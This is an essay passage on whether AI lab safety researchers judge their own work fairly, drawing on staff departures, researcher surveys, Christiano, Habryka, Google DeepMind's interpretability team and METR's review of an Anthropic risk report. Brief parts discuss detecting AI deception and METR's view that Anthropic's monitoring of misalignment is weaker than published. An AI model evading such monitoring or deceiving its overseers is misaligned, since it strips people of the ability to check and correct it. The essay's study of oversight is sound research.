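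Huxiu concludes that the interviewees knew about the dangers of AI when they joined, and often joined because of them, but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Jeff Wu, who worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic, says OpenAI talked about the benefits of AI and played down the extreme risks, while Anthropic talked about the risks and needed its competitors to be villains. He says both ended up building stronger AI.

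If that pattern is typical, people leave the labs because they believe their own company will handle AI badly. The belief that AI might kill everyone draws people in and doesn't push many out. The staff who remain can therefore become more united in trusting their employer while still being frightened of the technology, which is close to what reporters find when they talk to them.

The eight interviews are weak evidence of how common each reason for leaving is. A magazine is more likely to interview someone who left in protest than someone who left to earn more at a rival. Several interviewees also now do work that benefits from concern about the labs. Brundage's auditors need companies to submit to audits, and Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts attract more readers when people are worried.

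### Why many worried people stay

Many worried employees stay at the labs. More than 1,100 lab employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development. When Coxon resigned, two current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Earlier leavers had given similar warnings, but this open support from colleagues was new (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

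People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave or complain and try to change it, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first, though their complaints would have been the most useful. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad partly because its most demanding customers had switched to lorries. Loyalty delays exit and gives voice more time to work. There is some evidence for Hirschman's view that exit and voice are substitutes. In 1980 Richard Freeman found that American workers in unions, which give them a way to complain, quit less often than similar non-union workers, even after he allowed for differences in pay.

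Leaving is a stranger choice when the organisation could harm everyone. A customer who stops using a bad railway escapes its delays, but a researcher who leaves an AI lab is still exposed to any catastrophe it causes. Hirschman saw that people in this position may stay to prevent something worse, and that the worse things get, the more necessary staying seems to them. He was thinking of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign in protest. One of them, James Thomson, had described how colleagues came to treat a dissenter as the house doubter. They listened to him politely, which eased his conscience but didn't change policy.

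Former lab staff describe something very similar. Kokotajlo said OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. Coxon said that if both sides are polite enough, you can tell someone at Anthropic that they are about to destroy the world, have a pleasant conversation about it and end the video call. He also thought staying at a lab was a way to cope with powerlessness, since people there can at least watch the next model being trained. These accounts all come from people who spoke up without success, and anyone who did succeed had less reason to leave.

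*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers and other employees said they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. It is hard to say how much the researchers contributed, because executives were also responding to public anger, and a company spokesperson said that what OpenAI sees in its own technology drives its policies. There were also limits to what employees could do, since OpenAI had just fired three of them for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

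These researchers could speak up because they could leave. Curi reports that the best are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. A junior evaluator whom the lab could replace in a month lacks this protection, so the doubts an outsider hears from inside a lab may come mostly from its most sought-after researchers.

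Public departures can't have changed the balance of opinion at the labs much. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements between 2023 and September 2026. If 30% of a company's 5,300 employees think its work does harm and 20 of them resign, the share falls to 29.7%. Departures can transform a team of 30, as they may have done at OpenAI, but shifting opinion across a whole company would take hundreds of quiet ones. There may have been that many. The labs know how many people leave each year and could ask them why, but they don't publish the answers.

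### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped start Britain's nuclear project because he feared a German bomb, and later joined the American project at Los Alamos. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he explained why he left. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, so he no longer had a reason to be there and asked to go home.

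American security officers suspected Joseph Rotblat of spying for the Soviets. He answered their accusations, but agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons for leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had last seen in Poland before the war. He left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944, and his colleagues didn't learn that he had doubts.

Rotblat also described why other scientists stayed after the German threat had disappeared. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would damage their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no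 moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what to do with it.

He wrote this forty years later, after spending most of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, and he couldn't be sure what his colleagues had thought. But if he was roughly right, attrition explains almost none of the apparent agreement at Los Alamos. Only one scientist is known to have left on grounds of conscience, and the others with doubts stayed, either to wait for the test or out of concern for their careers.

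Some of the project's scientists did speak up. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman to restrict the use of the bomb. Truman apparently never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. Scientists who had planned to raise the moral questions after the test had only three weeks to do so before the bombing. Neither leaving nor speaking up seems to have changed the outcome.

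### The argument against urging people to leave

*Devil's Advocate*, a forum post replying to a request that people stop advancing AI capabilities, argues that if conscientious people leave the labs, less conscientious people will run them. It grants that the field is dangerous. If thoughtful people avoid the field, it says, progress will slow if capable people are scarce, and may stop if too few remain. But if enough capable people remain, the field will carry on at about the same pace with less conscientious staff. The post argues that AI passed this point some time ago, and that thoughtful people should join the strongest teams at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

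The argument depends on how easily a lab can replace the people who leave. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 capabilities researchers would object to a reckless launch, and a campaign persuades 15 of those 30 to leave, and nobody else. If the lab easily replaces them with people who wouldn't object, the work continues as before with half as many objectors. If it can't replace them, it loses 15% of its researchers and the work slows. Curi's reporting that the best researchers are in very short supply suggests that the real outcome is somewhere between these two, and that it varies with how senior the leavers are.

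A commenter replied that conscientiousness doesn't help anyone align an AI system and only makes people less willing to build one. Nobody can refuse to build AI and keep a job at a lab, so in the commenter's view the lab loses nothing useful when conscientious people stay away.

The reply goes too far, because a careful person may report an awkward test result that a careless one would ignore, and OpenAI did shelve a model after its own tests went badly. But the commenter has noticed a gap in the argument. The successes that researchers described to Curi all concerned political donations and bills, and none stopped the company from building a stronger model. The people urging researchers to leave worry most about the company building stronger models.

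The argument also overlooks the influence people can have after they leave. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, far more than he could have reached as a pretraining researcher at Anthropic, and they prompted colleagues who stayed to say publicly that they agreed with him. Hirschman thought voice works best when the threat of exit is credible. An executive who has just lost a good researcher over safety has more reason to listen to the next one who complains, so departures may give the objectors who stay more influence.

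*Devil's Advocate* is more convincing on how departures change the mix of opinion among those who remain. Suppose a public appeal to quit persuades 15 of the 30 doubters in the imaginary safety team to leave, and none of the 70 believers. In the next poll, 82% of the team will say their work does good, up from 70%, and the lab can truthfully announce that its safety staff are more confident than before.

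## What surveys and practitioners' own verdicts show

A lab that polls its safety team hears only from people who joined and haven't left. Outside surveys reach thousands of researchers at companies and universities, so they can roughly test whether researchers' opinions depend on their employer. If company pay led people to play down the dangers of AI, company researchers should express less concern than academics.

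### Fear of AI by employer

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known series of these surveys since 2016. Her team conducted the latest in 2024 and released the results in 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that it covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 invitations went to tens of thousands of people, so the response rate was probably below 10%.

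*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the 2023 survey, which asked nearly the same questions and compared researchers in industry with those in academia. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading venues the year before. They offered $50 and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Of the 18,459 people whose email addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5% in both groups. For extremely good outcomes, the median was slightly higher among industry researchers, at 12.75% compared with 10% among academics.

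So there is no sign that a company salary makes researchers less afraid, though industry researchers were less likely to reply. The survey also can't show how a $10 million stake affects a person's answers, because "industry" here covers anyone at a company that publishes AI research, and few of those people hold anywhere near as much equity as Anthropic's staff.

Answers varied more with how much people had thought about the subject than with where they worked. Those who had thought a lot about it gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject put the risk much higher, at about 50%, before the event began. The wording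 of the question differed a little and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the difference is probably due to who chose to attend.

Survey teams have stakes too. Open Philanthropy, which also pays for AI safety research, helped fund the 2023 survey. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find and that, as far as she has observed, her team doesn't think about funders much. This is the same kind of evidence the Anthropic employee offered when he defended his equity, and it is no stronger here. Her better argument is that the median is still 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the issue, since they are unlikely to have filled in a survey to promote a cause.

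A rival survey by a team at University College London (UCL) suggests that researchers are less alarmed. The team questioned 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that the answers suggest they are not. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents the work as a check on a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4% and adds that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms.

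The two surveys contradict each other less than it seems. A researcher can put a 10% chance on extinction and still name fake videos as the biggest worry, because they already exist. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other danger listed. People answering an open question mention whatever comes to mind, but asking them for a probability of extinction makes them think about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises Grace's survey for framing its questions that way.

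Neither survey separates safety researchers from everyone else. Field (2025) does in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, but only 111 people took part, about 10% of those he emailed. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
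| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, and chance could easily explain the gaps between them in a sample this small. Safety researchers answered differently from both groups on the first three statements, but there were only about ten of them. (Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so perhaps only seven answered.) Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that trains people to work on AI safety. Their answers mainly confirm that people who fear AI go into the field.

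Field also found that the least worried people were the least familiar with safety research, and suggested teaching them its basic ideas. That might change some minds, but Trammell's model, in which sceptics drop out early, predicts the same pattern.

### What the surveys didn't ask

Suppose two researchers at the same lab both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks it would be 12% without the lab's safety team, while the other thinks it would be 8%, because the team's work has helped the lab sell its products and speed up the race. They disagree about whether the team does good, but they would give the same answer to every question about risk in these surveys.

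A person's view of AI policy also doesn't settle whether they think their own work does good. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A safety researcher could agree and still believe that staying at the lab is best until governments act.

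The nearest thing to a verdict on safety work is a survey question about its priority. In Grace's 2023 survey, 70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now, and 72% said so in 2024. Presumably they think the research does good on the whole. Most of them don't do it themselves and so had no career in it to defend, which makes their opinion better evidence than the agreement of safety staff. But the question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risk, and left out the harm it might do by accident. It also didn't specify where the work would happen, so a critic who wants every safety researcher to leave OpenAI for a university could have answered yes.

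Only 17% of respondents agreed with Field's statement that safety work slows progress and wastes time. This is a poor measure of how many think the work does harm, because critics of lab safety work usually argue that it speeds progress up. Remmelt Ellen, who thinks lab safety work does net harm, could have disagreed with the statement as strongly as anyone at Anthropic.

Interviews can get closer to practitioners' judgments of their own work. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the nonprofit FAR.AI published in 2024, reports on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions included which activity would reduce the risk most, whether it could backfire, and what big mistakes the safety community had made. The experts did not agree on the mistakes. Some thought the community had fed the AI race by supporting the leading companies, and others thought it had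 campaigned for an unhelpful pause.

Those answers are three years old and are about the movement as a whole. Criticising one's movement is easier than criticising one's own job, because someone else may have made the mistakes. Everyone the interviewer approached already accepted to some degree that AI could be an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available. A handful of interviewees objected to the project because they thought safety researchers already spend too much time on how their work is supposed to help.

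### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

Some commentators think the labs don't mean their warnings about extinction, and issue them to advertise how powerful their products are, distract from harms happening now, or encourage regulation that shuts out smaller rivals. If they're right, asking whether lab staff judge their work fairly would have little point, because the staff wouldn't be reporting their actual judgments.

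Alexander, who also helped write the AI Futures Project's best-known forecast, thinks these stories are clearly false. He argues first that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, citing Grace's 2024 results and the fears of Hinton, Bengio and researchers who gave up lab jobs and equity. The identical medians for industry and academia in 2023 support this argument. The UCL survey casts some doubt on how worried academics are, but it doesn't suggest that company staff worry more, which we would expect if the marketing story were true.

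His individual examples are weaker. Hinton spent about ten years at Google, so he is hardly an outsider, and a list of people who quit and then warned the public leaves out those who left quietly. Jacob Coxon's account of his colleagues is more useful. He wrote, in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone down their fears for the press. People faking alarm to sell products would presumably sound more frightened in public than in private.

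Alexander's second argument is that Dario Amodei voiced fears about AI too early to have made them up to raise the value of Anthropic, which he founded in 2021. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an 80,000 Hours interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. The same year he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that the labs might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body.

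This is a good answer to the charge of marketing. It doesn't help defend the belief that Anthropic makes the world safer, because Anthropic didn't exist in 2013. Amodei's fear has lasted, but his idea of what to do about it has changed. In 2017 he hoped that labs would cooperate, and in 2021 he helped found a new competitor. He may have had good reasons, since by Alexander's account his side usually lost its arguments at OpenAI. Still, there is no record of what he thought of Anthropic before he had a stake in it.

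A lab founder who sincerely fears AI could be running a lab that helps or one that harms. If sincere fear is equally common among founders of both kinds of lab, learning that a founder's fear is real should not change an outsider's opinion of whether the lab helps or harms. Bengio, who wants people to leave the labs, assumes that many of the people inside are sincere.

### Christiano on human feedback

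A few practitioners have publicly judged their own work. Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF, the method of training models on people's ratings. He left OpenAI in 2021 and set up a nonprofit for alignment research. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI used RLHF to turn a language model into ChatGPT, he published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on the Alignment Forum.

He stood by the work he had done on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. In his view, it was the simplest plausible way to make a model do what people want, so researchers needed to get it working before they could study the harder problems it leaves unsolved. He thought this work had done little to speed up AI, because companies could have got much of the commercial benefit from other techniques, and because holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate their models and then catch up suddenly. But he warned against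 treating all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities research about as much as $10 billion of investment would have, and he credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

They were arguing about r in the toy formula, the share of the speed-up that would have happened anyway. Christiano thought r was high. But if he was right, other people would probably also have discovered the method's limits before long, so he would have to discount some of the benefit as well as the harm. The size of that discount depends on whether those people would have cared about the limits, which no one can now find out.

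Christiano's verdict suited his interests. He no longer worked for OpenAI and had no salary to protect, but RLHF was his best-known achievement, and judging it harmful would have meant concluding that he had helped start a dangerous race. He also gave reasons that a reader can check and refused to defend everything others had done with the method, but his verdict didn't settle the dispute.

He has since become more frightened. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This isn't a retraction, since someone who thinks catastrophe is close might regret having sped AI up or might be glad to have started alignment work early.

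### Habryka and the Lightcone offices

Habryka judged one of his own projects more harshly. In August 2021 his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety and related causes. In March 2023 he and his colleague Ben Pace published *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which explained why they were closing the office.

One of Habryka's reasons was that he no longer trusted the community the office served. He thought that people worried about AI had helped to create the leading labs, and that much of what was called safety work was speeding AI up. As he understood Anthropic's plan, it would do a lot of capabilities research to become one of the influential developers, and then behave better than the others. If the people using the office were doing harm, making them more productive increased that harm.

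This went against his interests in several ways. He gave up a successful project, told many of his friends and neighbours that their work might be harmful, and risked annoying donors who thought well of the labs. But the office was expensive, and money for such projects had become much scarcer after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major source of donations, collapsed in November 2022. Lightcone also had a new project, converting a former hotel in Berkeley into a conference venue. He therefore gave up less by closing the office than someone with no other plans would have.

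Lightcone kept running LessWrong, where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, and its conference centre has since hosted many events for the same community. Habryka may have judged that the forum and the centre do more good than free desks, since critics of the labs can use them too. His doubts led him to change what he built, but he stayed in the field.

### Interpretability researchers change course

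Interpretability researchers have criticized their own work more publicly than most. In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team released a large free collection of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one idea that a person can name. In March 2025 the team reported disappointing results from using these tools to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not seen in training. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's activity, did better. The team said it would give this line of research lower priority.

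Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued in May 2025 that interpretability won't reliably reveal whether an AI system is deceiving people, and should be one safeguard among several. That December he and his colleagues set out what they called a pragmatic vision for the field. They had largely given up on fully working out how a large model works, and proposed choosing problems where they could measure whether their methods helped.

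These judgments went against the team's interests. It had spent years on the approach and had persuaded many young researchers to take it up, so on the sunk-cost account it should have found reasons to continue. The team probably reached these judgments because it had a test with a clear result, in which it could compare two methods on the same task and see which performed better. Nobody can run such a test on whether interpretability helps the world.

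The researchers could also change course comfortably, since they changed their methods but kept their jobs, their employer and the name of their field. An interpretability researcher who decided that the whole field mostly helps labs build stronger models would not have that option.

Judging how useful the work is also doesn't determine whether it does more good than harm. In the toy formula, suppose the benefit b is 4 and the work adds 3 units of harm, for a value of +1. If the researcher learns that b is only 2 and the harm stays the same, the value falls to −1. But if the technique is also half as useful as expected for building stronger models, the harm falls to 1.5 and the value is +0.5. So a researcher who learns that a safety technique is less useful than expected has reason to estimate the harm again, though the estimate may not change.

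Others read the evidence differently. In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's result, Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. Anthropic's team had its own results to go on, but had also put more into the approach than anyone else. Nanda's disappointment with his tools hasn't made him less worried about AI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

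### One claim judged from inside and outside

Practitioners and outsiders usually judge different things, which makes their opinions hard to compare. One exception came in October 2026, when METR, the evaluation group that Joe Benton had joined, reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had stated there that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was the same.

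METR gave different reasons, though. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

A survey that asked both organisations whether the risk was low would have recorded a yes from each, but their reasons matter more than their answers for judging whether safety work does good. If the models are safe because they are weak, the safety team has so far prevented little catastrophic harm, and that reason for reassurance will disappear as the models improve. If the models are safe because of the safeguards, the team can take credit.

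METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but its critics couldn't have known that the full evidence was less flattering. We can't tell from one review how often this happens.

METR isn't a neutral judge. It began as a team inside Christiano's nonprofit and its staff move in the same circles as the people they assess, which could make it lenient. Its services are also worth more if labs can't vouch for themselves, which could make it harsh. The mixed verdict is some evidence that neither bias determined the result, since METR could have left out the criticism to please Anthropic or refused to call the risk low to alarm the public.

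Both leading American labs have now given such assessors access. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

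Embedded assessors are mainly useful for learning what staff and companies don't disclose. They can read internal messages, hear doubts that staff won't voice in public and see near misses that a company doesn't announce. They could also collect evidence that outsiders never see about whether safety work does net good or harm. For instance, someone who sits in on a release meeting can write down what the executives were planning before the safety team reported.

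Assessors inside a lab are less of a remedy for bending. An assessor who spends every day with the safety team will make friends there and learn its arguments, much as a new employee would. The comparison with banks isn't entirely reassuring, because David Beim of Columbia University, who reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis, found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched. Moving assessors between labs every year or so would help, and so would asking them to record their opinion of the lab before they arrive.

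### The missing study

The surveys cover many people at a single moment, and the public verdicts come from a few people who chose to speak. A study would settle much of the argument about bias if it asked the same people what they thought of the work before they joined a lab, while they were there and after they left, but nobody appears to have done one. Joe Carlsmith comes closest to having such a record because he published his views on AI risk years before he joined a lab, but he is one unusually reflective person.

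The study should start with applicants, including those who are rejected or turn down an offer. An independent team would collect the answers and promise that no employer would see any individual's answers. The team would ask each person for the probability that a named piece of work does more good than harm, then for the assumptions behind that estimate, such as how much of the harm would happen anyway. It would repeat the questions every year, whether or not the person had changed jobs.

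The most useful comparison is between people whom a lab only just hired and people whom it only just rejected, since the two groups should be similar at the start. Suppose both groups, when they apply, give an average probability of 65% that such work does good. A year later, the average is 75% among those who got the job and still 65% among the others. Working at the lab then raised the average by about 10 points, and selection at entry can't explain the rise. Selection at entry would appear as a gap at the start between people who accept an offer and people who turn it down. If people who leave in the third year gave lower answers in the second year than those who stay, attrition is raising the average among those who remain. If people are more favourable in public than in confidence, the difference measures how much they withhold their doubts in public.

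That 10-point rise could still come from learning about the lab rather than from motivated reasoning. To test this, the team could ask both groups to predict things that will soon be known, such as whether the lab will delay a launch this year because of a safety finding. Staff who have learned something true about the lab should forecast better than the people it rejected, while those who have only grown fond of it should expect more delays than happen.

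People who have left a lab would provide another test, ideally after they have sold their shares. If their opinion of the lab's work rose because they wanted to think well of their employer, the rise should fade after they leave, whereas a rise based on real knowledge should last. But a rise might also last because they had spent years rehearsing the lab's arguments, so a lasting rise would be harder to interpret than one that fades.

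If the true effect is 7 percentage points, like the gap between debaters on opposite sides, and answers typically vary by about 25 points around the average, the study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for everyone's first answer could halve that number, if first answers predict later ones well. No single lab hires that many borderline candidates for safety research, so the team would have to recruit several labs or work with the fellowships that train newcomers and already turn many applicants away. Some people would stop replying, and the team could report the same kind of range as for any cohort with missing leavers.

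Campaign groups should take part on the same terms. If new staff at an organisation that opposes the labs become surer each year that lab safety work is harmful, and applicants it narrowly rejected don't, that would suggest motivated reasoning as much as the opposite drift would at Anthropic.

The labs could make this easy because they already have lists of applicants and leavers. They also ask candidates why they want the job, though answers written to impress an employer are a poor record of doubts. OpenAI's expected listing would change what its staff have at stake on a date that no safety researcher chose. Researchers who recorded staff opinions before the listing could compare people with large and small holdings afterwards. Anthropic has already listed, but many of its employees can't yet sell most of their shares, so researchers could still record their opinions before they can.

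## How far to discount a practitioner's judgment

Nobody appears to have measured how biased safety researchers are about their own work, so anyone who hears their verdict has to decide how much to trust it. If a critic says that an alignment researcher believes in the work only because a lab pays for it, the researcher can answer that this doesn't settle whether the belief is true. Philosophers call rejecting a belief merely because of its origin the genetic fallacy.

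The researcher's answer works well for arguments that other people can check. A reader who can follow a researcher's case should do so, and can ignore who pays the researcher. But much of the case depends on judgments a reader can't check, such as how far a rival lab would have got anyway. Facts about how someone reached such a judgment can show that it is unreliable without showing that it is false. Philosophers call these facts higher-order evidence, because they concern how reliable someone's thinking is rather than the question itself.

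### When the cause of a belief matters

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen realised he would probably have held the opposite view if he had gone to Harvard, and this disturbed him.

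Suppose a graduate has offers from Anthropic and from a group that campaigns against the labs, and picks Anthropic because it is nearer home. Two years later, the graduate is convinced that Anthropic's safety work does good, but also suspects that two years at the campaign group would have left them just as convinced that it does not.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts from the fact that the cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In his example, he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, which both causes and supports the belief. Similarly, a researcher can come to believe that their work does good after watching it delay a dangerous launch, and the delay is also evidence for that belief. Working at the organization could cause the same belief, but it wouldn't support it in the same way.

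According to Katia Vavova, who argues against this position, White thinks irrelevant causes of a belief are worrying only because they draw attention to something else, usually disagreement. On this account, Cohen should be bothered that able philosophers at Harvard reject his view, and a safety researcher should worry about well-informed critics but not separately about the salary.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country, a citizen who found out should become less confident, even though everyone there agreed. She also imagines someone who reads some data in an experiment and becomes convinced that pets help elderly patients. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden images to push half the participants towards that conclusion, but can't say who was in which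 half. The participant can't infer from the convincing data that they were in the half that wasn't influenced, because the data would have seemed convincing either way.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments that led to it. The graduate should therefore set aside everything they have heard about whether lab safety work does good, and ask which of the two employers was the better place to find out. If Anthropic's staff see far more of what happens before a release, the graduate has some reason to trust the view they formed there. If both employers were equally likely to win over a newcomer, the graduate should become less confident.

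White and Vavova also disagree about how much independent support a belief needs. White worries that if people had to prove their own reliability before trusting their reasoning, they would have to give up nearly all their beliefs, so he thinks they must sometimes be allowed to rely on that reasoning. Vavova agrees that such a demand would go too far, but her rule requires people to revise a belief only when they have evidence of error, and the mere possibility of bias isn't evidence.

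Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, is stricter. He compares a person who knows about bias to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can ruin people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. The pilot can't restore confidence in a fuel calculation by rechecking it, and needs something like an oxygen gauge. Psychologists have found that people tend to overlook their own biases, so Ballantyne thinks anyone who knows about that research needs a positive reason to believe they have avoided bias.

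The two rules have much the same implications for a safety researcher. The experiments in which people came to favour a side they had been randomly assigned are evidence of error, and they apply to anyone who has spent years arguing for one side. Neither rule specifies how far the researcher should revise their judgment, which Vavova says depends on how strong the influence is and how likely it is to have affected that judgment.

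Some cases are too unclear for either rule to settle. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi calls them gray cases, in which learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that this can still be a reason to investigate further. A researcher who isn't sure whether two years at a lab have distorted their view could at least spend a week talking to well-informed people who think the work does harm.

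### Accusing other people of bias

Ballantyne wrote mainly about people who use bias to dismiss their opponents. The crudest way is to reason that the work does harm, so anyone who says otherwise must be biased. Anyone could use that reasoning to dismiss whoever disagrees with them. An accuser makes a better case by identifying something that tends to distort this kind of judgment, such as equity, showing that it applies to the person in question, and looking for anything that might offset it.

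He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, Aksel's father says that Aksel played better than Kirsten. Most people would rightly give his opinion little weight. But they should give it more if he judges such contests for a living and has been trained to avoid favouring his own students.

Lab researchers often point to their expertise in a similar way. Most of that expertise is in machine learning, which gives them better information about the systems but doesn't teach them to judge their own work impartially. Their expertise is a good reason to listen to them, but it doesn't show that they have avoided bias.

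A listener can also have reason to discount the judgment of people who aren't biased. Ballantyne credits this point to an anonymous referee, who gave the example of a juror hearing an expert witness. The juror knows that the lawyer looked for an expert who would help one side, and may discount the testimony even if the expert is sincere. A lab creates the same problem when it chooses which of its researchers will talk to a journalist.

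### What an insider's answer is worth

Suppose that 95% of a lab's safety researchers would call their work net positive if it were, and that 80% would call it net positive even if it did harm. An outsider who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely then hears one of the researchers say the work is net positive. That answer is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, times as likely if the work does good as if it does harm, so the probability the outsider assigns to the work doing good should rise only from 50% to 54%.

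If the researcher says that the work is net negative, the outsider learns much more. Only 5% of researchers would say so if the work did good, compared with 20% if it did harm, so the outsider's credence that the work does good should fall from 50% to 20%.

The outsider doesn't need to know whether the 80% comes from motivated reasoning, recruitment, departures or silence, because the calculation is the same. But nobody has measured the figure, and the value of a yes depends heavily on it. Throughout the table, the 95% stays fixed and the outsider starts at 50%.

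| Share who would say yes even if the work did harm | Credence after one yes | Credence after one no | Credence after ten independent yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 9% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% | 85% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% | 63% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column assumes that the researchers' errors are unrelated. If one shared influence decided all ten answers, the other nine would add nothing to the first, and at the 80% rate the outsider's estimate would stay at 54%. Colleagues probably fall between these extremes. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure used earlier for people who work together, ten researchers provide about as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, which would raise the outsider's estimate to roughly 61%.

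A few dissenters greatly reduce the outsider's confidence that the team's work does good. If nine of ten independent researchers say yes and one says no, that confidence is 54%, compared with 85% if all ten say yes. With eight yeses and two noes, it is 20%, because the outsider expected 80% of the team to say yes even if its work did harm.

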